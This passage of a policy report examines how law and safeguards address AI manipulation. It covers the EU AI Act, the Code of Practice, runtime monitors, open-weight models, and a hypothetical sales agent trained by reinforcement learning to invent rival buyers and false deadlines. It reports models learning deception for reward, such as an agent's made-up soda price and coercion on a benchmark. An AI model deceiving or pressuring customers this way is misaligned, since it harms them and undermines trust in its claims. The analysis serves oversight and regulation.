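A company can't escape the EU AI Act's ban on "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" just by showing that it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect is enough. The word "purposefully" is harder to apply to a model that learned to deceive because deception earned rewards. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission took the view that the ban can cover systems that pick up manipulative techniques from training data or human feedback without anyone intending it. The guidelines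 don't bind the courts, which will have the final say. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Because the ban requires significant harm, it does not cover many of the effects that researchers measure, such as a shift of a few points in someone's opinion. Akbulut and colleagues look for smaller harms because inflicting serious ones on participants would be unethical and because small harms to many people can add up. A separate ban in Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, but it also requires significant harm.

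The Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. As Starace and colleagues note, the Commission's guidelines confirm that a system built only to study deceptive stimuli falls outside the Act.

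A university could therefore train a deceptive prosecutor model and study it in a laboratory. A company that used the same model to sell insurance would not be exempt, nor would a developer that tested a sales agent on real shoppers before launch. Data protection law still applies in the laboratory. Starace and colleagues proposed their Deception Research Levels partly because the AI Act has no specific rules for this kind of research.

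### The Code of Practice and rules elsewhere

The EU also regulates the most powerful general-purpose models before anyone builds a product with them. The Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can show that they meet their duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. Under the Code, harmful manipulation is one of four risks they must always assess. The other three are cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

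The Code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. A signatory must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, test the model, add safeguards and report to the EU's AI Office. If the risk is still too high, the signatory must withhold the model. OpenAI signed the Code, so it must assess manipulation for the European market even though it dropped persuasion from its own framework.

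US states have mostly passed narrower rules. Since 2019, California has banned hiding that a bot is artificial in order to mislead people into a purchase or a vote. Texas has prohibited AI systems intended to encourage self-harm, violence or crime since January 2026. Since 2022, China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which also cover systems that generate content, have banned designs that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.

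### Safeguards while the model is running

Refusal works best when a request is openly harmful. The results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 show that developers can make attempts at persuasion on extreme topics rare, but an instruction to maximise profit contains nothing openly harmful for a model to refuse. TechRepublic recommends adding explicit limits to a business agent's instructions, such as no false claims to suppliers and no price coordination. It cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce anyone reduced the worst behaviour in all the models tested. However, instructions may be less reliable after training that rewards only results, as the prosecutors in Wei and colleagues' study showed.

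General monitors for manipulation raise too many false alarms when manipulation is rare. A business can run a narrower check by comparing what the agent writes with the business's records. Before an email goes out, software could look up every price the agent says it has paid and hold the email if no invoice matches. This would have stopped Opus 5.5's claim about the $1.00 sodas. TechRepublic also suggests human review of negotiation claims, refund denials and other decisions above a set level of risk or value. The reviewer must be able to stop the agent, which the management address in Vending-Bench could not do.

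Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. This addresses deceptions that depend on the AI passing as human, such as romance scams. It does less against bad advice from a system that people know is an AI. For example, Sabour and colleagues' manipulative assistant steered many people who knew it was an AI.

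Limiting personal data probably does little to reduce political persuasion, since it made little difference in the large British study. It may do more to protect vulnerable users like those Williams and colleagues' model singled out. A shorter memory would also keep an agent from exploiting something a customer confided weeks earlier. But if the company deletes its logs as well, an auditor can no longer see a deception that built up over many conversations. The company could instead keep the logs where auditors but not the agent can read them, though this would reduce the customer's privacy.

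### Why open-weight models escape most safeguards

All of these measures work only if whoever runs the model applies them. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer, without a monitor or a disclosure notice. The developer has no user account to suspend and can't recall the copies. Google DeepMind acknowledges that releasing weights may allow others to remove any safeguard trained into a model or deployed with it.

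The law still applies to the person who uses the model, but a regulator has to find that person first, which is difficult if a scammer runs the model privately from another country. The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems, but not those that fall under Article 5 or Article 50.

Small models also fall below the threshold for systemic risk. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens, that gives

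6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³,

or about a fourteenth of the threshold. Yet this is the small model that Hackenburg and colleagues made as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. The threshold measures the computation used in training, which is a poor guide to how persuasive a small model can become with the right data.

### A sales agent trained on negotiation data

Suppose a European furniture shop fine-tunes an open model with 8 billion parameters on negotiation dialogues, then uses reinforcement learning to get higher prices. The agent learns to tell customers falsely that another buyer has made a higher offer and that the current price ends tonight. A customer who would have bought a sofa for €840 pays €900.

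The agent might do well on FAR AI's test, since refusing to recruit terrorists has little to do with how it sells sofas. A study with shoppers could compare it with an honest agent selling the same stock. Higher prices alone wouldn't prove manipulation, because the trained agent might also describe the sofas better. In the most direct test, which would follow Andon Labs' approach, the shop would give the agent a sales record with no rival buyers and count how often it claimed there was one.

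No company framework would stop the shop. One retailer is unlikely to cause harm on the scale that Google's critical level requires, and the shop isn't using Google's model. If it had built the agent on Claude, Anthropic could close its account for deceiving customers. The Code of Practice doesn't apply either, because the original model is too small. Even if that model were larger, the Commission would generally treat the shop as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if its fine-tuning took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

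The agent's conduct fits Article 5(1)(a) fairly well except for the last element, significant harm. The shop uses the system in the EU, and the invented buyer is a deceptive technique, though a lawyer might dispute that the deception was purposeful. The study with shoppers could show that the lie changed people's decisions. But a loss of €60 is probably not significant harm, and it's unclear whether a regulator could add up the losses of thousands of customers. The case would be much stronger if the agent talked people in debt into loans they couldn't afford, and Article 5(1)(b) might then apply as well.

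The shop faces more legal risk from ordinary consumer law. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading claims that are likely to change a consumer's decision, even if they cause no significant harm. It specifically bans rushing customers by falsely saying that an offer is available only for a very limited time. California's bot law would not stop the agent from inventing a rival buyer if the agent had disclosed that it was an AI, though general laws against deceptive selling would still apply.

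The research exemption would cover the agent while it practised on simulated customers, but not a trial with real shoppers. Before such a trial, the shop could block the agent from mentioning any rival offer or deadline that isn't in the shop's sales records. It could also stop rewarding the agent for higher prices obtained with false claims.
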